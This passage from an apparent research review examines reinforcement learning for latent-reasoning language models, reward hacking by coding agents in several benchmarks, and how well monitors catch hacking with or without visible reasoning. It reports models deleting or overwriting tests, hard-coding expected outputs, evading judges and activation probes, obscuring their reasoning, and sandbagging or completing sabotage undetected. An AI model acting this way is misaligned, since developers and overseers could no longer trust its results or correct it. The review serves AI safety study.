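*Latent-GRPO* (2026) traces the instability of these methods to three problems. One is that noise can push the thoughts into regions where the model has no experience, and the model then often reasons without stopping. *Latent-GRPO* therefore starts from a model that has already learned latent reasoning by imitation. It also gives an advantage of zero to any attempt that reaches the length limit and leaves it out of the group's average.

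This remedy could itself lead to reward hacking. A wrong answer gets a negative advantage, while an attempt that never finishes gets an advantage of zero, so a model facing a hard problem could do better by not finishing. Responses stayed short in the experiments, so this does not seem to have happened there.

A single update can also push a word's probability in the wrong direction. In SofT-GRPO, the push on each word after a success is proportional to 1 − exp(−ε), which is negative whenever the noise ε is negative. Suppose "check" had drawn −0.2 and "open" 0.0 in the example. "Check" would have made up 99% of the thought, yet a success would have lowered its probability. The pushes average to zero over many draws, as any score does, so they add noise to the gradient without biasing it. *Latent-GRPO* makes all the noise positive, which removes the reversals but means that the update no longer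 follows an exact probability. In an experiment without this change, training collapsed.

The remaining problem arises when several attempts succeed in different ways. For example, a coding agent could start well by either reading the date parser or running the tests. A text agent samples one of these first steps, but a latent agent trained towards both may form an average thought that leads to neither. All attempts form their first thought from the same prompt, so *Latent-GRPO* trains that thought only on the most probable successful attempt.

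Exact backpropagation from commands would avoid the reversed pushes, which come from scoring the noise. It might also avoid the averaging, because it adjusts a thought to make good commands more likely rather than to match a particular vector. Thoughts could still drift into unfamiliar regions.

With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.7% on four hard benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for text GRPO and 24.4% for SofT-GRPO from the same latent starting point. Its reasoning averaged 1,649 steps, against 5,466 tokens for text GRPO. If an agent's reasoning shrank by the same factor of 3.3, the decision count in the calendar exercise would fall from 10,600 to about 3,600. That saving would come from shortening the reasoning, not from differentiating through it.

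### Other ways to score a thought

*LEPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Gumbel noise but scores a thought more simply. After a success, it trains the model to give the candidate words probabilities that match their weights in the thought. If all the weight is on one word, this is the ordinary policy gradient. The models form 32 or 64 thoughts and then switch to text. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 45.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for text GRPO.

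Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with deterministic thoughts, which averaged 42.8%. In this version, reinforcement learning trained only the final answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well backpropagation through the thoughts would have worked.

Coconut's thoughts have no word probabilities to perturb, so You and colleagues obtain randomness from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They compute each thought four times with different parts switched off, fit a Gaussian to the four results and use it to score the thought the model actually formed. The Gaussian serves as a surrogate policy, which lets them train existing Coconut and CODI models on a reward, with at most 12 thoughts.

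Given eight attempts at each problem in the MultiArith benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter Coconut model solved 57.1% of the problems at least once, up from 45.0%. A CODI model's accuracy on GSM8K without dropout rose only from 55.22% to 55.27%. As with soft tokens and SofT-GRPO, the larger gains came from having many attempts.

### Rewarding every loop

Looped language models do latent reasoning by running their internal vectors through the same layers several times before producing each token. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Williams and Tureci (2026) trained two versions of one such model, Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters.

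Ordinary GRPO on Ouro is already a small example of what the LessWrong proposal would do. The loops are deterministic, so the derivative of each sampled token's probability passes back through all of them. Williams and Tureci think this is a poor way to train the early loops, because the reward reaches them only through the last. Their method, RLTT, reads off the next-token probabilities Pᵗ after every loop t and replaces the score of the sampled token with a weighted sum:

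ω₁∇log P¹(token) + ω₂∇log P²(token) + …

where the weights ω add up to 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, the larger model averaged 38.8% before this training, 42.5% after GRPO and 51.2% after RLTT. Part of the gain came from shorter solutions, since GRPO's often ran into the 3,072-token limit. On MATH-500, though, RLTT was still ahead with 4,096 tokens.

Williams and Tureci say that RLTT reduces the "effective credit-assignment horizon", by which they mean the number of loops between the reward and an early vector. RLTT doesn't change the decision count, because the model still samples every output token. The reward span is still the whole answer.

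RLTT also departs from the exact policy gradient. The model samples its token from the last loop only, so the extra terms are not part of the gradient of expected reward. They train the early loops to predict the tokens that appeared in successful answers. The experiment suggests that a direct signal at each latent step can train the model better than exact derivatives through the steps, even when the chain is short. Backpropagation alone may therefore not make latent reasoning easy to train.

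### A chess model that ignored its thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to choose chess moves. The model first learned to imitate written explanations with five sections. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two sections with four deterministic Coconut-style thoughts and left the rest in words. Replacing a third section, which brought the total to six thoughts, cut the share of legal moves from 48% to 19%, so Kshirsagar went back to four thoughts before applying GRPO.

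The reward was −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate. For other legal moves, it rose towards 1 as the move approached the best one found by the chess program Stockfish. After 150 training steps, the share of legal moves had risen from 48% to 61% on 100 test positions. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 to none. But the model found Stockfish's best move only about 9% of the time, no more than before.

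Kshirsagar writes that GRPO's gradient reached only the words after the thoughts. The mathematics does not require this limit, because backpropagation from a good output can also train the thoughts that made it likely, unless the software treats the stored thoughts as fixed inputs.

The model's four continuous thoughts had little effect on its play. When Kshirsagar replaced them all with one average vector or with random vectors of the same size, the model played just as many legal moves. Removing them lowered performance by a few points at most. The original thoughts were also nearly identical from one board to the next. The same was true before reinforcement learning, so GRPO had improved the model without making it reason about the position in vectors.

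In another run, Kshirsagar backpropagated through the thoughts themselves. At each thought, the model used Gumbel noise to pick one of its 20 most likely words, and the gradient passed through the probabilities used for the pick. Kshirsagar did not score thoughts individually, which makes this the run closest to the LessWrong proposal. At first, only 44% of the model's moves were legal, because it was not used to thoughts of this kind, and this rose to just 50% in 150 steps. The model still made 15 false claims of checkmate.

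This is weak evidence against backpropagation. The method uses an approximate derivative that Kshirsagar acknowledges is biased, each result comes from a single training run, and the thoughts were already almost empty when training began. In other models, the latent thoughts do affect the answers. Kshirsagar cites Switch, a mathematics model trained with GRPO, whose accuracy fell by 9.5 points on selected problems when its developers replaced its latent vectors with random ones.

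The table compares the methods. Coconut learns by imitation, and the others use reinforcement learning.

| Method | What trains the thoughts | Does each thought count as a decision? | Parameters | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Derivatives through the whole chain | No | 124 million to 3 billion | Usually 6 |
| Soft tokens | Score of the noisy vector | Yes | 3 to 8 billion | Up to 512 |
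| SofT-GRPO | Score of the noise | Yes | 1.5 to 7 billion | Thousands |
| LEPO | Match to the sampled weights | Yes | 3 to 7 billion | 32 or 64 |
| Latent-GRPO | Approximate score, positive noise only | Yes | 1 to 7 billion | About 20 on easy problems, 1,650 on hard ones |
| Surrogate policy | Score under a fitted Gaussian | Yes | 124 million to 3 billion | Up to 12 with Coconut and CODI |
| RLTT | Word probabilities after every loop | No, but every output token does | 1.4 to 2.6 billion | Several loops per token |
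| Chess model, main run | No direct gradient, according to Kshirsagar | No | 14 billion | 4 |

### No agents and no counts of reward hacking

An agent has to alternate between reasoning and acting, perhaps 20 times in the calendar exercise. Zhou and colleagues say LEPO can't do this yet, because its models form all their thoughts before writing. You and colleagues train a stopping gate that could in principle decide when to end each turn's reasoning, but they tested it only on mathematics problems. Ouro could work as an agent without design changes, because it runs its loops before every token, but Williams and Tureci tested it on single questions, including short programming problems.

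The closest thing to reward hacking in these studies occurred in a model that reasoned in text. In an early version of the chess experiment, Kshirsagar gave the model points for making a legal move, plus points for making a good one. The model learned to collect the easy points for legality, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar then made legality a condition for earning any points for quality. The latent model trained only on this corrected reward, so the study can't show whether it would have exploited the original flaw sooner or later than the text model.

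We can't answer the question from mathematics scores either. The graders in these experiments compare a final answer with a known correct one, so a model can seldom score well without solving the problem. It also has no files to change and no later turn in which it could benefit from tampering. An accurate latent reasoner might therefore be at least as likely as a text reasoner to delete a failing test, and its mathematics scores would be the same.

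The better results with many attempts are just as ambiguous. They suggest that soft training preserves a wider variety of solutions. In the calendar exercise, this would make both a real repair and a deleted test more likely to appear in a group of attempts, and GRPO would reinforce both.

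## Observed agents: how reward hacking varies with task length

In ordinary agents that reason in text, the number of reward hacks usually rises with task length. Most of this evidence comes from four 2026 benchmarks, which test already-trained models on tasks of different lengths without changing their weights. The results therefore do not show how a lower decision count or a shorter reward span in training would affect hacking, but they can help identify why long tasks lead agents to hack.

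### Longer chains and larger programs

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all from 2025 or earlier, giving each a command shell and a Python interpreter. The tasks belong to four families, one of which is searching server logs for the cause of a fault. An agent is given either a single step or a chain of up to seven, where each step needs the previous step's output. Software checks the full log of each run for exploits, such as using answers left near the task files, altering the code that measures the result or inventing the output of a skipped step.

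Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five steps and then levelled off. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so that average represents about five chains out of 65, and the curve for any single model is mostly noise. Chains of simpler tasks showed a similar pattern at lower rates, with 2.3% at length five.

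*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures task length in lines of code. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel, which takes about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, for example with a database query that joins two tables and then groups the result. *SpecBench* measures hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

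Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of task size. On tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden test pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), so code size alone poorly predicts the gap on a particular task.

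Deliberate exploits like deleting a test were rare, and most of this gap had other causes. In a typical case, an agent wrote a database whose features worked separately but not together. The database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. In the most striking exploit, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the right outputs for the visible tests, and its program passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. Both programs did well on the visible tests and failed the intended task, but the database may only show that large programs are hard to build.

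### More opportunities

A longer task gives an agent more chances to hack, so the share of runs with at least one hack can rise even if the agent is no more likely to hack at each step. An agent with a 1.5% chance of hacking at each step will hack at least once in 1.5% of one-step runs, 7.3% of five-step runs and 10% of seven-step runs. This effect would produce a smooth rise, whereas Thaman's curve jumps and then flattens. However, 65 chains per length are too few to rule out that the effect explains a large part of the trend.

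Long tasks also give an agent time to look for weaknesses. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects in *SWE-Marathon* that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as rewriting a large server-management system in another programming language. They tested 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each project, for a total of 1,300 attempts. A language model then checked the record of each attempt for exploits.

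In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work that contained one. Exploit attempts occurred on 15 of the 20 projects, and several took 30 to 40 steps or more. MONA is meant to discourage this kind of slow preparation.

Every project in SWE-Marathon is long, so these rates cannot show a trend with length. They do differ widely between models on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and two models produced 96 of the 132 submitted exploits. Thaman found a similar contrast between two DeepSeek models built on the same base, where V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had one of 13.9%. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly by imitation, though the two differ in other ways too.

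### Harder honest work

Longer tasks are usually harder, which makes a shortcut more attractive. Desai and colleagues report that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same project. In one case, the agent concluded after about 25 steps that doing the job honestly was infeasible and turned to an exploit.

Thaman made harder versions of the tasks but left the same kinds of exploit available. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harder versions also had tighter time limits and more hidden checks, so the extra steps may not fully explain the increase.

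Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, came closer to separating difficulty from length. They placed games and puzzles next to a simulated file system with planted ways to cheat, so that software could reliably detect each planted hack. When they made three of the games harder, hacking increased for most of the models and games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden word, they raised the difficulty by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, which also made the game shorter. In their Wordle example, a model set out to exploit the game when it had only two guesses. Looking through files did not use up a guess, so the cut made honest play harder without making the hack any harder.

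Models hacked less often when the hack was harder. The deeper Roth and colleagues buried the file with the answer, the less often models read it. Hacking seems to depend on how much easier the hack is than the honest solution, and a long task often widens that difference.

This gives some indirect support to the argument that exact derivatives could reduce hacking by making agents better at solving tasks honestly. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models. But more capable models don't always hack less. In Thaman's tests, o3 solved 87.9% of tasks and had an exploit rate of 11.8%, while the less capable GPT-4o solved 79.5% and had an exploit rate of 0.9%.

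### Weaker checking

Thaman attributes the jump at length five to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, an agent can usually check its own output, for example by counting records. The fifth step is scored on data the agent never sees. On this explanation, the jump comes at five because that is the shortest chain with a step the agent can't verify, and length itself would matter little.

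The task descriptions don't fit this account perfectly. In the family about making programs faster, hidden tests begin at the third step, yet Thaman reports the jump at five in all four families. The benchmark lets agents attempt step five on its own, which would test the account directly. If agents exploit the step as often in isolation as at the end of a chain, the cause is the missing feedback, but if they exploit it less often, the earlier steps must contribute.

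In SpecBench, longer tasks had far fewer visible tests per line of code. The nine shortest tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, and the eight longest averaged 54 for 45,600, or about one per thousand. An agent writing a large program could therefore get much more of the code wrong without losing any score.

More thorough tests helped only on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers think the extra tests help when an agent can build the right program but has had no signal to do so.

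The agents in SpecBench also worked inside a search loop that produced many versions of a program and chose between them by visible score. In the compiler case, the search had already found a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it chose the program with the stored answers because that program scored higher. Further search did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst cases became worse. Like the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues studied, the search selects for a hack without changing how training assigns credit.

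Thaman protected the grader better by restricting the agents' access to files, randomising intermediate outputs, verifying individual steps and moving the grading out of the agents' reach. These measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly changed the success rate. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 132 submitted exploits earned any reward. Desai and colleagues could count only the exploits they detected, because one that escaped both the checks and the later audit would look like an honest success. But if a developer trained agents on these projects, the detected exploits would get no reinforcement, however many decisions the update credited.

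### What the agent remembers

A long task also fills the agent's context with a record of what it has already tried. Roth and colleagues tested the effect of this by having models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. Three models played 20 such series each. The first hack often came only after several games, but once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

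Once the model has found a file with the answer, the discovery stays in its context and makes the next hack much easier. This is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive". Hacking may also have been likely from the start in some series. Moving the file between games, or removing the first hack from the model's context, would help distinguish these explanations.

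The models' weights did not change between games, so this was not reinforcement learning. But the result suggests how reward span could matter if a developer trained on such a series. Suppose an agent finds the file in game 4 and uses it to win that game and the next six. If rewards are undiscounted and reach back through the whole series, the search in game 4 gets credit for seven wins. If they reach back only to the start of each game, the search gets credit for one win, though the update still favours the hack.

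### How one long-horizon agent learns

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Tencent trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a real computer terminal, sometimes for more than 300 turns on one task. When an attempt ends, the software runs the task's tests and sets the reward to the number of tests passed divided by 20. The model gets this reward at the last token and none for individual turns. The discount factor is 1, so the reward span is the whole attempt.

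A critic, a second network of the same size, predicts the final reward from each point in the attempt. The usual formula for the advantage adds up the changes in this prediction from one token to the next. Without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves

advantage = R − V(s)

where R is the final reward and V(s) is the critic's prediction just before the token.

This distinguishes between turns better than basic GRPO does, which GiGPO is also designed to do. If an agent on the calendar exercise weakens the tests in turn 3, an accurate critic's prediction rises sharply at that point. The tokens up to and including the command that weakens the tests therefore get a large advantage, and later tokens get almost none.

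Yang and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO on the same tasks and with the same reward. It solved 51.7% of a separate set of terminal tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps. The version with the critic started at 49.4%, reached 56.2% by step 10 and peaked at 64.0% at step 110. This kind of comparison could show how credit assignment affects hacking in agents, but they measured only performance.

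Yang and colleagues defend against hacking mainly by filtering the tasks before training. A language model audits each task, and the team rejects those with leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, hidden requirements or tests too weak to show that the task was completed. During training, the tests run inside the sandbox the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest making the test files read-only.

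They also watched for attempts that grew longer just to collect more passing tests. This happened in experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, where turn counts grew out of control. In the main run, the average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21, then levelled off while performance improved. But turn counts are an unreliable sign of hacking. In another run, the average rose from 22 to 30 because a fault in the software that summarised earlier work made agents forget what they had done and repeat it.

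The team's method of collecting attempts could also favour hacks. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, the software starts about 560, trains on the first 512 to finish and discards the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that this favours quicker tasks. If hacked attempts use less than half the tokens of honest ones, as they did in SWE-Marathon, they are also less likely to be discarded.

### The missing training comparison

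No published training report appears to measure how an agent's turn limit or credit assignment method affects how often it hacks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training run in which coding agents retrieved the reference solution instead of writing their own, until the developers cut off access to it. It also compares how several ways of calculating advantages and weighting the loss affect validation reward and the variety of the model's output, but not how they affect hacking.

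*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose average number of turns per attempt rose from 50 to 130 during reinforcement learning. The developers had a system for blocking hacks, but as the model became more capable, it found new commands that revealed the right answers. Because attempts grew longer as capability increased, we cannot tell from this case which of the two led to the new hacks.

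The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the chatbot experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Moving from single replies to whole conversations increased decision count, reward span and task length together, but the pattern of hacking hardly changed. Agents may differ from chatbots because they can prepare a hack over many actions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that hacking may be more pronounced in longer tasks for this reason, but leaves the experiment to future work.

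Models can hack severely even on short tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a small test bed that keeps the true reward separate from the proxy. The paper first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) showed a hack. These models all began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero and learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. The hacking rates of two Qwen models peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Most models that had not seen examples of hacking showed no strong tendency to hack, and training on the imperfect reward could still improve them.

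## Hidden reasoning: what graders and monitors lose sight of

Researchers can count only the hacks they detect, and an agent's plan to cheat often shows most clearly in its written reasoning. The LessWrong proposer nevertheless saw an advantage in latent reasoning, because an agent can't manipulate a reward model with reasoning that the reward model never receives. Whether latent reasoning makes agents safer depends on what it hides from the grader and from a monitor.

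The evidence here is about what graders and monitors can see. Most of it comes from models that reason in text or answer without reasoning. The comparisons keep all three horizons (decision count, reward span and task length) the same, so they do not test the effect of any of them.

### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

A developer who trains an agent on the calendar exercise can choose among three arrangements.

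| Arrangement | What the grader can read | What a monitor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning, shown to the grader | Reasoning, commands and results | Reasoning, commands and results |
| Text reasoning, withheld from the grader | Commands and results | Reasoning, commands and results |
| Latent reasoning | Commands and results | Commands and results |

Switching from withheld text to latent reasoning hides nothing more from the grader, but it leaves the monitor with less to read.

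Latent reasoning makes it hard for a developer to grade a model's reasoning by accident, because the reasoning is in vectors that a reward model can't read, but better software checks would also prevent this mistake. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but disclosed that it had accidentally done so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An outside reviewer concluded in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

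Even when a grader can't see an agent's reasoning, the agent can learn to produce output that fools it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model that wrote no reasoning, and part of its reward came from a language model that judged its answers. The model still learned to write hacked answers that the judge accepted. The reward model that Bhaskar and colleagues used never saw the reasoning either, and their reasoning model still exploited the planted flaw. A coding agent could similarly learn to mislead a reward model through its final report, however it reasons.

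### What a monitor misses without the reasoning

The best-known measurements come from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied an OpenAI reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini as it learned to write code that had to pass unit tests. The model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every exercise. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers could check how many uses of them a monitor had caught.

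The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model told to look for this kind of cheating. One version read everything, and the other read only the agent's actions and final output.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and output | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

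Precision is the share of alarms that matched one of the two hacks. It understates the monitors' accuracy because some of the other alarms were for real hacks of different kinds.

Without the reasoning, the share of hacks that the monitor missed rose from 5% to 40%. How much this matters depends on how common a hack is. If the misses are independent, even a monitor that catches only 40% of early exits will miss ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so it will soon detect a hack that spreads through training. Baker and colleagues' staff also noticed the early exits at about the same time as the monitor did. A hack that works in a single exercise may appear only a few times, so the lower detection rate matters more. With access to the reasoning, the monitor also caught hacks of this kind, such as placeholder code in exercises with thin tests. The share it caught is unknown because nobody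 had a complete list.

These figures may overstate the gap for today's monitors, since a stronger model than GPT-4o could probably infer more from the actions. But according to OpenAI's later paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can still be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

If a monitor can spot an agent's plan to cheat, developers can penalise the agent for it during training. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so, and counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed every test but failed once they restored the originals. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, and said so openly in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only this reasoning caught almost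 every case.

They then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent solved more exercises honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. A developer without the hidden check on the tests would have seen an agent that appeared to have stopped cheating.

Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with using the monitor only to filter finished solutions. They left the ordinary agent's reward unchanged and rejected any solution the monitor flagged, allowing up to 32 attempts. Early in training, the penalised agent produced honest solutions more often than the ordinary agent, and accepted cheats no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, its accepted cheats rose quickly, while the ordinary agent's stayed rare. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary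 agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

The result may be less severe for complicated hacks. The agent only had to make a simple edit that needed little planning, and the monitor had no access to its actions. Baker and colleagues suspect that an elaborate hack would be harder to carry out without reasoning about it in words. They still recommend leaving the reasoning out of the reward.

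The proposer was therefore right that graders should not read reasoning. Keeping graders away from the text keeps it useful to a monitor, but this rationale does not apply to latent reasoning, which leaves no text for a monitor to read.

Withholding a model's reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it from distortion. Baker and colleagues note that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give cleaner-looking answers could also make its reasoning less revealing. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, as evidence that output-only monitors may have this effect.

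The policy gradient can also discourage an agent from stating its plans, even when the monitor never reads them. Suppose a monitor reads only the commands in the calendar exercise and deducts a point when the agent deletes a test. Basic GRPO applies the lower advantage to every token in that attempt, including the sentence in which the agent planned the deletion, so training discourages stating the plan as well as deleting the test. A developer could apply the deduction only to the command tokens, but some of its effect would still reach the reasoning through the shared weights. Latent reasoning would have the same problem, because backpropagation would carry the deduction into the vectors, and nobody could read them to see what had changed.

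### Monitors that have only outputs and activations

Wong and colleagues trained a model that answered without reasoning, so their monitors had only its output and internal activations to read. Monitors of an agent with latent reasoning would have roughly the same information. The experiments therefore give some idea of how well monitoring might work after a switch to latent reasoning, although the model had only 4 billion parameters.

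In the coding experiment, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Wong and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 400 steps and repeated each setup ten times with the exercises in a different order. Without a monitor, the model ended up hacking in all ten runs.

One study tested two kinds of monitor, a judge (a larger language model that read the answer) and a probe (a small classifier that read the model's activations). Most runs still ended in hacking when flagged answers lost points. Both monitors had been accurate before training, but the model learned to exploit their errors. With the probe, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe detected less, even though training used the probe's output only as a penalty and did not backpropagate through it.

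Artificial monitors whose errors were random did better. At 70% or 90% accuracy, they matched or outperformed the real ones, which had been at least as accurate at the start. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, so only the average payoff matters. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Their figures fit a deduction of 3 points for each flagged answer. If a is the monitor's accuracy and s the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, then

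hack = 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

and the two are equal when a = 1 − s/2. At the 35% success rate in their example, a monitor with random errors has to be more than 82.5% accurate to make honest work pay better. At a 20% success rate it needs 90%, and at 49% only about 76%.

Easier exercises should therefore make monitoring easier, and Wong and colleagues found less hacking on them. They compared a hard set, of which the untrained model solved 20%, with an easy set, of which it solved 49%. On the easy set, 60% of runs without a monitor ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier exercises seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it.

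The unmonitored runs probably differed because the easy set gave the model more honest successes to reinforce before it discovered the hack. The incentive can't explain the difference, because the hack still earned 3.5 points and honest work earned less at any success rate below 100%. This supports the idea that an agent's behaviour can depend on whether honest skill or hacking improves faster. That idea is also the best argument for more precise credit assignment, but here the improvement came from the choice of exercises, with the sampling and policy gradient unchanged.

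Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost entirely wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the shift in activations, though the model still hacked in some runs. More capable judges also worked better. After training with the strongest judge, the model solved 19.4% of held-out exercises honestly, compared with 12.7% with the original judge.

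Wong and colleagues combined these lessons in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong guess, improved versions of the judge and the probe each cut hacking by more than 22 percentage points compared with no monitor. In a biography-writing task, where the model padded its answers with invented facts, the best judge cut hacking by 86 points and the best probe by only 9. The weak probe result is a concern for latent reasoning, because developers who can no longer read an agent's thoughts would have to rely more on probes.

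### Text reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

How much graders and monitors lose without text depends on how informative the text would have been. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that text will become less informative as models improve.

The study uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that does this well could also plan a hack without writing it down. The second is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning should look like. A model that follows them well may be better able to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

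OpenAI found that models reason better without text when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI describes its measures of reasoning without text and controllability as imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence for the link with perplexity.

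Controllability has risen quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that none followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a forum post that quotes OpenAI's test results at length, reports that in September the new GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of reasoning traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*: many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

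This somewhat weakens the objection to latent reasoning, since developers would give up less by abandoning text that was already becoming less informative. But the decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output, without using a monitor. Earlier training had made the reasoning of three models less informative, and this stage improved monitoring in all three. Latent vectors could carry just as much information about the output, but neither a person nor a language model could read them.

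### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

Astra prompted a public argument about neuralese in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

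*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the news site The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny that it uses recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers rejected the idea that Astra reasons in neuralese. OpenAI's description of Astra's training in the system card does not mention recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats Astra's use of recurrent depth as established, while draganover, writing on 5 December, still described it only as reported.

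Recurrent depth is much more limited than the latent reasoning in the LessWrong proposal. A looped model such as Ouro still samples a token after each set of loops. That token appears in the written reasoning, which the model depends on to continue its reasoning. Full latent reasoning would pass vectors from one step to the next for a whole turn without producing any text.

If a single pass takes about 500 sequential operations, doubling the depth gives 1,000 between one readable token and the next, while a turn of 500 latent thoughts would give 250,000. Recurrent depth also does not change the number of decisions, so Astra does not test the proposal even if the report is accurate.

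OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak gave this as the cause, not changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that greater capability can explain the whole decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, so architecture could have contributed. However, OpenAI has not published a comparison of Astra with and without recurrence.

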